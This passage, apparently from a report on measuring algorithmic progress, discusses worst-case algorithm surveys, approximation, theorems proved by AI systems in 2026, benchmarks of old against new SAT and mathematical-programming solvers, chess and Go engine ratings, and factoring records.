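Liu's second category, the 15% she describes as very nearly optimal, also covers a wide range, because it includes any gap smaller than a factor of n. For a million items, the gap can be a factor of about 20 (log n), 1,000 (√n) or more. For many families, the only known lower bound is the trivial one, that a program has to read its input. Stronger bounds are very difficult to prove, so a wide gap may mean that a better algorithm exists or only that nobody has proved a stronger bound.

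These limits must partly explain why progress slowed after the 1970s. Liu reports that 7% of families improved in the 2010s, compared with about a third in the 1970s. Of the 113 families, 7% is about eight. If all eight were among the 41 or so families not yet at their limit, about a fifth of those improved in the decade. That is a respectable rate for problems that researchers had already studied for decades.

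### Memory

Processor speed has improved much faster than memory speed, so many programs spend their time waiting for data. An algorithm that takes fewer steps will not help much if it has to fetch just as much from memory. Rome and colleagues therefore repeated the survey for memory use, covering 118 problems and more than 800 algorithms. They counted only working memory, excluding the space for the input and the answer. Just 14% of the papers that introduced the algorithms had analysed their memory use, so the group had to work out many of the figures itself.

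For nearly 80% of the families, no later algorithm has improved on the memory use of the first, apart from constant factors. Memory use usually had less room to improve than running time. Storing a number takes at least one step, so an algorithm's memory use cannot grow faster than its running time, and for 84% of families the best algorithm needs no more working memory than the size of its input. The rest can run out of memory on fairly small inputs. An algorithm that needs n² cells of 8 bytes for n items fills the 32 gigabytes of a typical computer when n is 64,000.

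In 17% of the families, no single algorithm is best for both time and memory. Maximum subarray had this trade-off for a few years. Shamos's 1978 method was faster than Grenander's but used slightly more memory, and then Kadane's was faster than both without the extra memory. The share of families with such a trade-off has risen by about 1.8 percentage points per decade.

Rome and colleagues compared these gains with two measures of hardware, both for ordinary computer memory (DRAM) since 2000. Access speed rose by 3% a year and capacity by 24%. At an input size of a billion, 20% of the families improved faster than access speed. This mostly reflects the fact that a fifth of the families improved at all, because access speed is a very low baseline. Growth of 3% a year amounts to a factor of 11 over 80 years, and almost any change in the formula for memory use saves more than that on a large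 input.

The comparison also mixes memory use with memory speed. Halving the memory a program uses does not halve the time it spends fetching data. Reducing memory use helps most when the data becomes small enough to fit in the processor's cache, a small and much faster store. Memory capacity is the more natural comparison, and most of the algorithm families that improved also outpaced its growth.

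### Parallel machines

Parallel algorithms divide work among many processors. *Progress in Parallel Algorithms* (Tontici, 2024) found that since the 1980s more problems have gained from new parallel algorithms than from new sequential ones. However, most of the parallel algorithms did not reduce the complexity of the problem.

Adding up a million numbers on one processor takes 999,999 additions, one after another. With 500,000 processors, the machine can add the numbers in pairs, then add the 500,000 results in pairs, and so on, finishing after 20 rounds. That is about 50,000 times faster, but the speedup comes from using more hardware at once, because the total is still 999,999 additions.

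For other problems, each step depends on the previous one, so extra processors are mostly wasted. The halving search through a sorted list of a million names takes 20 checks, and the result of each check determines which name to check next. A thousand processors could check a thousand evenly spaced names at once, then check the remaining stretch of about a thousand names in a second round. This is 10 times faster because it takes 2 rounds instead of 20, but it requires about 2,000 checks, 100 times as many.

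According to Li and colleagues, who summarise Tontici's results, more than half of the problems have at least one parallel algorithm. The speedup is typically 10-fold to 100-fold on a personal computer and about a millionfold on a supercomputer. With a millionfold speedup, a linear algorithm can handle an input a million times larger in the same time, a quadratic one 1,000 times larger and a cubic one 100 times larger, while an algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps can handle about 20 more items.

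Most of these gains therefore don't count as algorithmic progress. They are better understood as what lets programs use hardware progress, much of which now comes as additional processors. A study that credits algorithms with a parallel speedup and also counts the extra processors as hardware progress counts the same gain twice.

### Approximate answers

Approximation algorithms trade some accuracy for speed. Li and colleagues surveyed them across the same 118 problems that Rome and colleagues used. Approximation had substantially improved the running time for about a fifth of the problems. Between a quarter and a third of the NP-hard problems had become solvable in polynomial time, though only approximately.

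Accepting an approximate answer makes the travelling salesman problem much faster to solve. An algorithm can guarantee a good route without finding the best one. It first finds the shortest network of roads that connects all the stops, which is easy to compute. This network cannot be longer than the best round trip, because that trip with one leg removed also connects all the stops. Driving along every road in the network twice visits every stop and returns to the start, so this route is at most twice as long as the best one. A more careful version lowers the factor to 1.5 and takes O(n³) steps. Both guarantees assume that a direct journey is never longer than a detour.

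Li and colleagues estimate that an approximate algorithm whose route may be up to 50% longer than the shortest can handle 100,000 stops in minutes, whereas solving a problem of similar size exactly took more than a century of processor time. A route that much longer would be expensive for a delivery company, but for stops on a flat map, other algorithms can get as close to the shortest route as the user likes. Their running time grows only linearly with the number of stops, though with large constant factors.

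The set cover problem is harder to approximate. It asks for the smallest number of sets that together contain every item, such as the fewest radio masts that reach every town. A simple approach repeatedly picks the set that covers the most items still uncovered. Approximation algorithms run in quadratic time, but their answers may use about ln n times as many sets as necessary, where n is the number of items. For a million items, that is up to about 14 times as many. Under standard conjectures, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a much better result.

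The surveyed problems mostly gained enormously or not at all. When Li and colleagues relaxed the limit from a constant error to any reasonable error, only set cover moved to a faster class. For three-quarters of the problems that have approximation algorithms, users can make the error as small as they like by accepting a longer running time.

Another AI result of October 2026, OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, shows that some of these limits are permanent if P ≠ NP. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in *Shtetl-Optimized* that the proof implies many optimisation problems are NP-hard to approximate even slightly better than a standard technique already does. One of them is maximum cut, which asks how to divide the points of a network into two groups with as many connections as possible between them. Liu lists it among the survey's families.

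#### Does this say anything about neural networks?

A neural network of a given size does a fixed amount of computation for each answer, or some multiple of it if the model reasons at length first. Complexity theory shows that a fixed amount of computation cannot solve certain problems exactly, so the network has to approximate their solutions. Few textbook problems have approximation algorithms with guarantees. Li and colleagues argue that if textbook problems are typical, many of the functions that AI models learn will also lack guarantees, and may be "intrinsically less robust than the algorithms they are replacing".

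A guarantee covers the worst possible input, but people usually judge a neural network on the inputs they have. So the point about guarantees, though fair, gives little reason to be sceptical about how useful deep learning will be.

The figure of one-fifth also understates how often approximation helps. Of the 118 problems, 60 had no approximation algorithms, many because they have yes-or-no answers, which can't be nearly right, and others because researchers had shown little interest. After further exclusions, only 28 problems had relevant approximation algorithms with a known running time and error. One-fifth of 118 is about 24, so approximation helped with most of the 28 problems where researchers could study it.

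A model can also write and run an exact program, so the network's own fixed computation no longer limits the answer. Several of the exact algorithms in this section came from AI systems.

### The theorems of autumn 2026

In October and November 2026, AI systems improved the running times for some of the most basic problems in computing. Several of these running times had not changed for decades.

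The discrete Fourier transform takes n samples of a signal and calculates how strong each of n frequencies is. MRI scanners and audio software depend on it. Calculating the frequencies one at a time takes about n² steps in total. The fast Fourier transform, which Cooley and Tukey published in 1965, takes about n log n. In October, OpenAI released an algorithm that lowers the exponent of the logarithm from 1 to 1 − 10⁻¹³. For a billion samples, ignoring constants, that saves a hundredth of one step out of 30 billion. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) did not expect anyone to use it soon, but argued that the ideas behind such results would have practical value once mathematicians understood them.

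On 24 November, OpenAI proved a much stronger result. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, describes it: the transform needs about n√(log n) operations, and no method can do it with substantially fewer. For a billion samples:

- gain = n log₂ n / (n √(log₂ n)) = √(log₂ n)
- √29.9 ≈ 5.5
- yearly factor since 1965 = 5.5^(1/61) ≈ 1.028

So the improvement is at most 5.5-fold, ignoring constant factors, or under 3% a year over 61 years. At the same problem size, going from n² to n log n was an improvement of about 33 million-fold.

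The proof applies to linear circuits, in which each operation multiplies two earlier values by constants and adds the results. Maier notes that this model leaves out the time spent moving data, which is most of the running time in real programs, and that the constants could be huge or sensitive to rounding errors. He expects scanners and audio software to keep using the old method.

Integer multiplication had a longer history of small improvements. In 1971, Schönhage and Strassen found a method that multiplies n-bit numbers in O(n log n log log n) steps and conjectured that O(n log n) was possible. Harvey and van der Hoeven proved them right in 2021 in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*, and most experts believed that nobody could do better. OpenAI's algorithm of October 2026 lowers the exponent of log n from 1 to 1 − 2⁻¹⁸², which has 54 nines after the decimal point before any other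 digit.

Many people made fun of how small this saving was, but Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, calls it enormous. All the progress from 1971 to 2021 had removed a factor of log log n, and any fixed positive power of log n eventually outgrows that. Both views are right, because the result removes an apparent theoretical barrier but saves only about 5 parts in 10⁵⁵ for a billion-bit number, where log log n is about 5. Within a week, others had increased the saving considerably. According to Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks these records, people had checked a version with an exponent of about 0.9985 by 11 October. That would save half a per cent at a billion bits, before constants.

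Linear programming already had polynomial algorithms, but their guaranteed limits on the number of arithmetic steps depended on how many digits the input numbers had. In November, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm, one whose step count depends only on the number of variables and constraints. *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (Huiberts, 2026) describes finding such an algorithm as one of the two big open problems in optimisation. A survey that reduces every algorithm to a formula in n has no obvious way to record this gain.

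Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) reports that the exponent for multiplying square matrices fell from 2.371 in August to 2.25 in October, and that OpenAI then proved 2.25 is optimal. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents the first algorithm that finds the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a general network in a number of steps that grows as the number of points raised to a fixed power below 3. This refuted another of the conjectures in Gasarch's notes.

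| Problem | Old steps | New steps | Gain before constants, input of 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier transform, n samples | n log n | n √(log n) | 5.5× |
| Multiplication, n bits | n log n | n (log n)^0.9985 | 1.005× |
| Matrix multiplication, s rows | s^2.371 | s^2.25 | 3.5× |
| All shortest paths, v points | v³ | v^2.9995 | 1.005× |

An input of a billion means about 31,600 rows for matrices, and about 31,600 points with a billion connections for shortest paths.

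These theorems would barely change the rates that Sherry and Thompson measured up to 2019. Three of the four problems in the table are in Liu's list of the survey's families (the Fourier transform is not), so at least 3 of 113 families improved in a single autumn, compared with about eight in the whole of the 2010s. But two of the gains are around half a per cent, and even the 3.5-fold gain for matrices adds only about 2% a year averaged over 60 years. None of the three moved to a different complexity class as the survey defines them, so they would not affect its estimates of how often families change class.

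Extending the survey to 2026 would probably lower the typical rate, because every family that has reached its limit would have the same gain averaged over more years. For maximum subarray, seven more years reduce the rate from 93% to 76%. The Fourier transform and matrix multiplication now have matching lower bounds too, at least in the models that the proofs cover, so they have little left to gain except in constants.

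## Old and new optimisation and logic solvers run against each other

Sherry and Thompson calculated algorithms' guaranteed performance on their worst inputs. For a few kinds of problem, researchers can measure the gain on realistic inputs instead, because programs from the 1990s still run. They run an old program and a new one on both an old computer and a new one, using the same test problems. Comparing the programs on one computer gives the software gain, and comparing the computers with one program gives the hardware gain.

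Most of the evidence comes from solvers, programs that accept any problem of a given kind and search for the answer. Three kinds matter here:

- Linear programming (LP) means choosing values for a set of variables to make a weighted sum, such as total cost, as small or large as possible while keeping other weighted sums within limits.
- Mixed-integer programming (MIP) is linear programming in which some variables must be whole numbers, since nobody can send half a lorry.
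- Boolean satisfiability (SAT), from the previous section, means meeting a list of conditions with true-or-false variables.

### A full table for satisfiability

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran old and new solvers on both an old and a new computer. The old computer was a 467 MHz Pentium III from 1999, and the new one was a 3 GHz Xeon server from 2019. They tested three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 MB of memory for each of 200 problems from past SAT competitions. The table shows, for each group of three solvers on each computer, how many problems at least one solver finished.

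| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 87 | 124 |
| New solvers | 124 | 198 |

Changing only the solvers and changing only the computer each added 37 solved problems, while changing both added 111. Software's share of the 111 depends on which change is counted first, because the new solvers added 37 problems on the old computer but 74 on the new one. The averages for individual solvers show a slightly larger effect from software. New solvers solved an average of 94 problems on the old computer, compared with 80 for old solvers on the new computer.

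Developers tune solvers to the machines of their day, which may explain some of these results. MapleSat19, which won a 2019 competition, solved the most problems on the new computer (195). On the old computer it solved only 77, while the other two new solvers solved 98 and 106. Fichte and colleagues had no firm explanation but suspected strong tuning for modern hardware. The old solvers also differed in how much they gained from the new computer. The number of problems solved rose from 37 to 93 for siege, but only from 73 to 76 for Grasp.

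The choice of test problems made a close result more likely. Fichte and colleagues rejected a collection from the early 1990s because a modern solver finished almost every problem in under a second. They also rejected recent competition problems, many of which were too large for the old computer whichever solver it ran. The remaining problems were in a middle range, within reach of old solvers and old hardware.

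### The 2010 claim and the model behind it

In 2010, the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology claimed that algorithms had in many areas improved faster than processors, and the claim reached a wide audience. *Software Progress Beats Moore's Law* (2011), a post by the University of Washington's computer science department, quotes the New York Times's coverage. In it, Edward Lazowska, who co-chaired the working group, said that algorithms had produced improvements that "make even the exponential gains of Moore's Law look trivial".

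The council's main example came from the mathematician Martin Grötschel. A production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve by linear programming in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. The council attributed a factor of about 1,000 in this 43-million-fold improvement to faster processors and a factor of 43,000 to better algorithms.

Robert Bixby, a co-founder of the companies behind the solvers CPLEX and Gurobi, had run the software half of this comparison. Bixby (2015), in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, gives the times for three versions of CPLEX on one 2 GHz Pentium 4:

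| Version | Time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| CPLEX 1.0 (1988) | 29.8 days | 1× |
| CPLEX 5.0 (1997) | 1.5 hours | 480× |
| CPLEX 9.0 (2003) | 59.1 seconds | 43,500× |

The 82-year figure is evidently the 29.8 days multiplied by 1,000 to allow for the slower computers of 1988. The model could hardly have been run in 1988, because it has about 1.6 million variables. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) note in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* that the largest model Bixby's 512 MB test machine could handle in 1999 was only slightly bigger.

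The council's production-planning example is a single model, which cannot represent all of linear programming. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, thought it had very likely been chosen to show a large speedup. Bixby's own averages are much lower. In *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (2012), Bixby reports that between 1988 and 2004 algorithms improved 3,300-fold over a whole set of test models, while machines improved 1,600-fold, or 66% and 59% a year. Algorithms therefore gained only twice as much as hardware over the test set, compared with 43 times as much in the council's example. In 2015, Bixby saw little improvement in LP algorithms since 2004.

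#### Mixed-integer programming: 30,000-fold or 68-fold?

The council also cited a 30,000-fold algorithmic improvement in mixed-integer programming. This matches Bixby's figure of 29,530 for CPLEX from 1991 to 2007, based on 1,852 models from real applications. Grace used the same data to conclude that these solvers had roughly doubled in speed each year. But Andrea Lodi, cited by Koch and colleagues, compared the same two versions directly and found an average speedup of only 67.9 on 1,734 models. Over 16 years, Bixby's figure amounts to an improvement of 90% a year and Lodi's to 30%.

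The difference probably comes from the method. Bixby's chart multiplies the average gains between successive versions, whereas Lodi compared the first version directly with the last. Lodi's figure is too low because the 1991 version solved only 15% of the models within the limit of 30,000 seconds, and a direct comparison has to cut off the other runs there. Bixby's method avoids much of this problem, but multiplying average gains is strictly valid only if every step covers the same models, and the set of models that two versions can solve keeps changing. Neither figure is a good estimate of what a typical user gained.

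Bixby then multiplied in Gurobi's gains from 2009 onward, for a total speedup of 1.1 million times by 2015, or 1.8× a year. A later version of the chart, in *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023), reaches 3.5 million by 2019. From the 2015 total, Bixby estimated that current software on a 1991 computer would beat 1991 software on a current computer by a factor of about 400. Replacing the 29,530 in that calculation with Lodi's 67.9 makes the two options about equal, much as they were for satisfiability. Hernandez and Brown also point out that the person who designed the benchmark and did the analysis headed Gurobi and had an incentive to show large gains.

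### Commercial solvers from 2001 to 2020

Koch and colleagues made a broader comparison, using solvers from several companies. They could test only three of the four pairings of old and new solvers with old and new computers, because the new solvers would not run on the old computer.

To measure the speedup from hardware, Koch and colleagues ran unchanged code for a special class of linear programs on an 870 MHz Pentium III and a 3.6 GHz Core i7. In slides on the study, they give average times over 16 problems of 1,146 seconds on the old machine and 56 seconds on the new one, a 20-fold gain. When other work kept the rest of the new processor busy, the average rose to 121 seconds and the gain fell to about 9.5-fold.

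To measure improvement in software, they ran all the solvers on the new computer with a limit of 24 hours. For each problem, they compared the fastest solver from 2000 to 2003 with the fastest from 2017 to 2020.

| | Linear | Mixed-integer |
|---|---|---|
| Test problems | 60 | 339 |
| Solved by both old and new | 56 | 105 |
| Software gain on those problems | 9× (12% a year) | 50× (22% a year) |
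| Hardware gain | 20× (16% a year) | 20× (16% a year) |
| Combined gain | 180× | 1,000× |

Over these two decades, hardware improved faster than software for linear programming and more slowly for mixed-integer programming. But the new solvers could use eight processor cores, while most of the old ones could use only one. The hardware figure measures the speed of a single core, so some of the 50-fold gain credited to software comes from the extra cores.

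The speedups also leave out the problems that the old solvers could not finish. Of the 240 problems in MIPLIB 2017, a public test collection, 149 remained unsolved after every old solver had run for a full day on the modern computer. The new solvers took 104 seconds on average for these and finished 123 of them in under ten minutes.

Faster hardware would not have helped the old solvers much with such problems. Only 14 problems in the whole study took them between 2 and 24 hours, so a computer 12 times faster would have added only about 14 to the number they could solve in two hours.

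### Evidence from competitions and newer releases

SAT competitions show progress over shorter periods. Grace compared the best times on 189 industrial and handcrafted problems that appeared in two consecutive competitions between 2007 and 2011. The best time fell by an average of 35% over two years, or 19% a year. The reduction was 13% a year from 2007 to 2009 and 36% a year from 2009 to 2011, although the organisers changed the computers for 2011. Grace's summary gives a lower range of 5–15% a year for SAT as a whole.

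Hand-picked examples improve much faster. Grace also reproduces times that João Marques-Silva collected to illustrate progress in SAT solvers. One problem took 311 seconds with a 1994 solver and 0.02 seconds with a 1996 solver. Another went from more than half an hour to 3.9 seconds in the same two years and to 0.18 seconds by 2003, but took 0.93 seconds with the 2008 solver. The largest gain usually comes when a problem first becomes solvable, and an average over many years doesn't show that jump.

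There is less evidence since 2020, and it mostly compares releases. *Enabling Research through the SCIP Optimization Suite 8.0* (2023) compares two consecutive versions of SCIP, an academic solver, on 1,708 runs of mixed-integer problems. The newer version was 1.17 times as fast and solved 1,478 of the runs, up from 1,445. Among problems that both versions solved, the speed improvement was 12%. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) describes new search methods and two improvements that a speed test would not measure: a mode that solves problems exactly, without rounding errors, and a tool that explains why a problem has no solution.

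According to *An overview of mathematical programming solvers*, several Chinese companies have released solvers since 2019, and some of these now rank among the best in public benchmarks. A study that follows one product can miss progress from new competitors, which is one reason to compare the best solvers of each period, as Koch and colleagues did.

### How the test set, time limit and average change the result

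Koch and colleagues used their own data to show how much the treatment of unsolved problems matters. When a solver runs out of time, the analyst can record the time limit itself or add a penalty by recording 10 or 100 times the limit. The same solvers on the same computer then produce these "speedups" on MIPLIB 2017:

| Time limit | Limit recorded | 10 × limit recorded | 100 × limit recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
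| 1 hour | 37× | 226× | 1,374× |
| 24 hours | 335× | 1,647× | 8,125× |

They instead reported the 50-fold gain and the number of newly solved problems separately. This is the best solution, because nobody knows how long the old solvers would have needed for the newly solved problems. But the 50-fold figure covers only the problems that the old solvers could solve, so it probably leaves out the largest gains.

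The selection of problems, by contrast, favours the new solvers. The MIPLIB 2017 benchmark included only problems that at least one solver of the time could finish within four hours and that took at least half of the solvers ten seconds or more. There was no such requirement for solvers from 2001, so some of the 149 newly solved problems reflect the selection rule. Koch and colleagues then dropped any problem that the new solvers could not finish in six hours.

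Developers also know which problems are in the test. *MindOpt Adapter for CPLEX Benchmarking Performance Analysis* (2023) describes tuning for MIPLIB 2017 as common among commercial teams. Its adapted version of CPLEX solved 232 of the 240 problems. Gains from such tuning may not carry over to a customer's own models.

Gains tend to be larger on difficult problems. In a comparison of CPLEX versions from 1997 and 2002, the average speedup was 12-fold, but it was 528-fold for models that had taken the old version more than 27 hours. Grace found the same pattern in SAT, where solving time fell by 9% a year for problems that had taken under a second and by 24% a year for those that had taken over 100 seconds. Chance may exaggerate the pattern. Listing a problem's constraints in a different order can change a solver's running time enormously, so a group of problems that the old solver found hard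 will include some on which it was unlucky.

The type of average matters too. Suppose one problem goes from 100 seconds to 1, and another stays at 100:

- mean of the two speedups = (100 + 1)/2 = 50.5
- geometric mean = √(100 × 1) = 10
- gain in total time = 200/101 ≈ 2

Koch and colleagues used a geometric mean, adding one second to each solving time so that tiny differences on easy problems would not matter. Grace averaged the fraction of the original time that each problem still needed, which in this example also gives a gain of about 2. Grace's 19% yearly reduction in time is equivalent to a 24% yearly gain in speed. This is close to the 22% that Koch and colleagues found for mixed-integer programming, but the similarity means little because they averaged their results differently.

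### Why solvers improved when the worst case did not

The production-planning model became 43,500 times faster to solve with the primal simplex algorithm, which George Dantzig proposed in 1947. The algorithm moves from corner to corner of the region of allowed solutions, improving the result as it goes. Developers found better ways to choose the next move and to do arithmetic on large tables of almost all zeros. In the worst case, the number of moves can still grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

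A better worst-case guarantee did little for users at first. In 1979, Leonid Khachiyan showed that the ellipsoid method solves linear programs in polynomial time, but Bixby recalls that people quickly abandoned it for practical computation. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* confirms that no implementation has performed satisfactorily. Narendra Karmarkar's polynomial method of 1984 was practical, and it led to the barrier algorithms that now compete with simplex. OpenAI's strongly polynomial algorithm of 2026 may or may not prove practical.

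For mixed-integer programming, the basic method is branch and bound:

1. Ignore the whole-number requirement and solve the resulting linear program.
2. If a variable that should be whole comes out as, say, 3.5, create two new problems, one in which it is at most 3 and one in which it is at least 4.
3. Repeat for each new problem, discarding any that cannot beat the best whole-number solution found so far.

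The number of these subproblems can grow exponentially, and most improvements aim to reduce it. In a simplified version of an example from Bixby's slides, the task is to maximise x + y, where both are whole numbers, possibly negative, and 2x + 2y is at most 1. The linear program gives x + y = 0.5. Branch and bound then never finishes, because x can keep rising while y falls, and new subproblems still give 0.5. But dividing the constraint by 2 shows that x + y is at most 0.5, and since x + y must be a whole number, it is at most 0. Setting both variables to 0 achieves this. The tightened constraint is a cutting plane, which removes fractional answers without removing any whole-number ones.

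On real problems, such reductions can be large. In one of Koch and colleagues' examples, the old solver on the Pentium III worked through 28,354 subproblems in 32 hours, while the new solver on the new computer needed one subproblem and 2.7 seconds. In another, the number of subproblems fell only from about 467,000 to 193,000, and the combined gain from software and hardware was 57-fold.

SAT solvers made a similar advance with clause learning. When a series of choices leads to a contradiction, the solver works out which of them caused it and adds a condition that rules out the same combination elsewhere in the search. Fichte and colleagues tested solvers that Donald Knuth had written in a uniform style to represent different periods. On the 2019 computer, with the same preprocessing, the clause-learning solver solved 104 of the 200 problems, compared with 45 for the basic backtracking solver.

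Some of these ideas were decades old before users benefited. Ralph Gomory published cutting-plane algorithms in the 1950s, but according to Bixby, commercial solvers relied on good branch and bound until 1998, when CPLEX began to use the accumulated theory. A survey of papers can therefore date such a gain decades earlier than a test of programs, because it counts from publication rather than from the software's release.

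All of these techniques exploit structure that real problems happen to have. Koch and colleagues observe that each new idea helps a smaller share of problems than the last. At the time of their study, five problems from the 2003 edition of MIPLIB were unsolved despite substantial effort.

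## Chess, factoring and simulation: progress read from ratings and records

Solver developers can rerun programs from the 1990s, but many other fields have only a list of past results, such as chess ratings or the largest number anyone had factored by a given year. These results combine the effects of better methods, faster machines and bigger budgets.

In 2013, Grace tried to separate these effects in six areas: satisfiability, game playing, factoring, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. Grace wanted to learn how fast an AI might improve once its intelligence depended on algorithms, and whether it would improve steadily or in jumps. The data came from competitions, rating lists, record tables and slides from talks, and Grace called the report "a collection of first glances". Its main finding is that gains from algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains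 from hardware and fairly smooth from year to year.

These percentages make sense on a scale where every doubling of speed counts the same. If hardware made a program 100 times faster, an algorithmic gain half as large would make it 10 times faster, and an equal gain would make it 100 times faster. Algorithms would then account for between a third and a half of all progress. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats the finding "with low confidence".

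### Chess ratings and the value of a doubling

An Elo rating predicts results between two players. If one is rated d points above the other, and a draw counts as half a win, then:

- expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A chess player rated 100 points above an opponent has an expected score of 64%, and one rated 400 points above has an expected score of 91%. The top rating on the Swedish computer chess list rose by about 50 points a year from 1985 to 2007.

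To split that gain, an analyst needs to know how many points a program gains when its computer becomes twice as fast. A rating gain on equal hardware then converts into a speed-up:

- equivalent speed-up = 2^(rating gain / points per doubling)

Chess programs search a tree of possible moves, and Grace cites an estimate that searching one level deeper requires about six times the speed. In the 1970s, Ken Thompson had versions of his program Belle play each other and found that each extra level added about 200 rating points, or 77 per doubling of speed. The gain was smaller above a rating of 2,000. Chess programmers on internet forums later used a figure of 60 points per doubling. The Swedish list moved to better computers in 2008, and Grace could attribute only 0 to 30 points to the doubled processor speed, after allowing for extra cores and a newer operating system.

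The choice matters a great deal. Suppose that computers doubled in speed every two years while programs gained 50 points a year:

| Points per doubling | Yearly gain from hardware | Yearly gain left for algorithms | Algorithms relative to hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 30 | 150% |
| 50 | 25 | 25 | 100% |
| 60 | 30 | 20 | 67% |
| 77 | 38.5 | 11.5 | 30% |

On these assumptions, Grace's whole range of 50% to 100% corresponds to values between 50 and 67 points. The evidence isn't precise enough to narrow the value to that range.

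Comparisons on equal hardware show that the software improved. In 2013, the best engine on another rating list was 256 points ahead of the best engine of 2006. That lead is equivalent to a 19-fold speed-up if each doubling of speed adds 60 points, or about a 370-fold speed-up if each doubling adds 30.

Nearly all of that gain came in one jump in 2008, with the program Deep Rybka 3. The jump is an exception to Grace's finding of smooth progress. The Swedish list shows a jump too, but its organisers changed the computers at the same time. On a third list, the top engines all lost about 200 points at the start of 2012. The old programs still existed, so the organisers had presumably changed their method. The developers of Stockfish, a leading open-source engine, warn that ratings from different pools of opponents are hard to compare.

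### Modern engines on old computers

Later tests avoided some of these problems by varying the computation directly. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) limited the number of positions that Stockfish 8 could search, to imitate slower machines. At the speed of an ordinary 1994 PC, the engine reached a rating of 2,850, about the level of the world champion Garry Kasparov. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, had needed 480 special-purpose chess chips. Hippke estimated the advantage of modern software at up to slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or 100 to 1,000 times as much computation. The advantage was smaller on even older machines, which can do little with any algorithm.

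AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that programmers design new chess engines for new computers, so part of the apparent gain is adaptation to larger machines. His *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021) offered a prize for measuring the gain on both old and new computers. For example, a new engine might beat an old one with 1% of the old computer's power, a 100-fold gain, while the old engine might need 10,000 times the new computer's power to catch up.

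Hippke then ran the reverse test over a shorter period in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computation to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Over the same period, good home processors became about 8 times faster at running the engine.

- software: 32^(1/8) ≈ 1.54, or 54% a year
- hardware: 8^(1/8) ≈ 1.30, or 30% a year

That is five doublings from software and three from hardware, so software contributed 167% as much as hardware, well above Grace's range. Hippke also measured the split in rating points. Giving the old engine 8 times the computation raised its rating by 189 points. This is half of the 379-point gap between the old and new engines on a list with many engines, but only 30% of the 631-point gap found by having versions of Stockfish play each other, a method that exaggerates differences. Hippke concluded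 that algorithms explain the remaining 50% to 70% of the gain.

The two results don't match well. Each of the first three doublings was worth 63 points, and at that rate closing the 379-point gap would take a 64-fold speed-up, twice what Hippke found. The direct figure of 32 is better because it requires no conversion from ratings, but it comes from games lasting 30 seconds or less. Since version 12, Stockfish has also used a neural network to judge positions, and the test did not count the computation used to train it.

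### Go and the arrival of neural networks

In Go, a weaker player receives extra stones at the start, so the number of stones measures the difference in strength. Grace found that programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. Progress was less steady in the Ing Challenge, which pitted programs against strong young players. The handicap at which programs could win fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year but didn't change over another three-year period, partly because the contest adjusted handicaps in steps of two stones.

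In experiments with three Go programs, doubling the computation added roughly 100 Elo points in the middle of the range and fewer at higher levels. Grace judged this consistent with hardware providing about half of the progress.

Neural networks made it harder to separate gains from algorithms and gains from hardware. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in history, using roughly 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue. A reply to Christiano's post describes a later program, KataGo, playing at strong amateur level on one processor core while evaluating just one line of play per move. According to the reply, older programs can't reach that level even on large clusters. If so, no finite speed-up would bring the old method to that level. Yet the network became practical only because new hardware could train it, so the improvement can't be credited wholly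 to algorithms or to hardware.

### Factoring records

Factoring a number means finding the primes that multiply to give it. The RSA encryption system depends on this being hard, and in 1991 the company behind it published a list of challenge numbers, such as RSA-250, which has 250 digits.

The simplest method divides the number N by every possible factor up to √N. Modern methods look for two squares that differ by a multiple of N. To factor 1,649:

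1. Square 41 and subtract 1,649, which leaves 32. Do the same with 43, which leaves 200.
2. Neither result is a square, but 32 × 200 = 6,400 = 80².
3. So (41 × 43)² and 80² differ by a multiple of 1,649.
4. The difference 41 × 43 − 80 is 1,683, which shares the factor 17 with 1,649. The other factor is 97.

For large numbers, the work lies in finding remainders that combine into a square, which requires remainders built from small primes. The quadratic sieve searches for these efficiently. The number field sieve, which replaced it for the largest numbers in the 1990s, arranges the search so that the candidates are smaller and more of them qualify. This changes how fast the work grows:

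| Method | Approximate steps | Extra work for 10 more digits, starting from 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Trial division | √N | 100,000× |
| Quadratic sieve | e^√(ln N × ln ln N) | 4× |
| Number field sieve | e^(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)) | 2.6× |

By these formulas, which leave out some slowly changing factors, the quadratic sieve reduces the work about threefold at 100 digits, and the number field sieve reduces it about 270-fold at 250 digits. The last formula used to rest on unproven assumptions. According to BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026), AI-generated papers from Google Research removed the need for those assumptions in November 2026, but did not make the method faster.

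Grace found that the factoring record had grown by about 5.5 digits a year, reaching 222 digits. But the processor time spent on a record, roughly adjusted for processor speed, had risen about 10,000-fold since 1990. The record attempts had no set time limit or budget. Grace considered comparing the actual effort with the effort expected for each size of number, but found it hard to choose a reasonable expectation.

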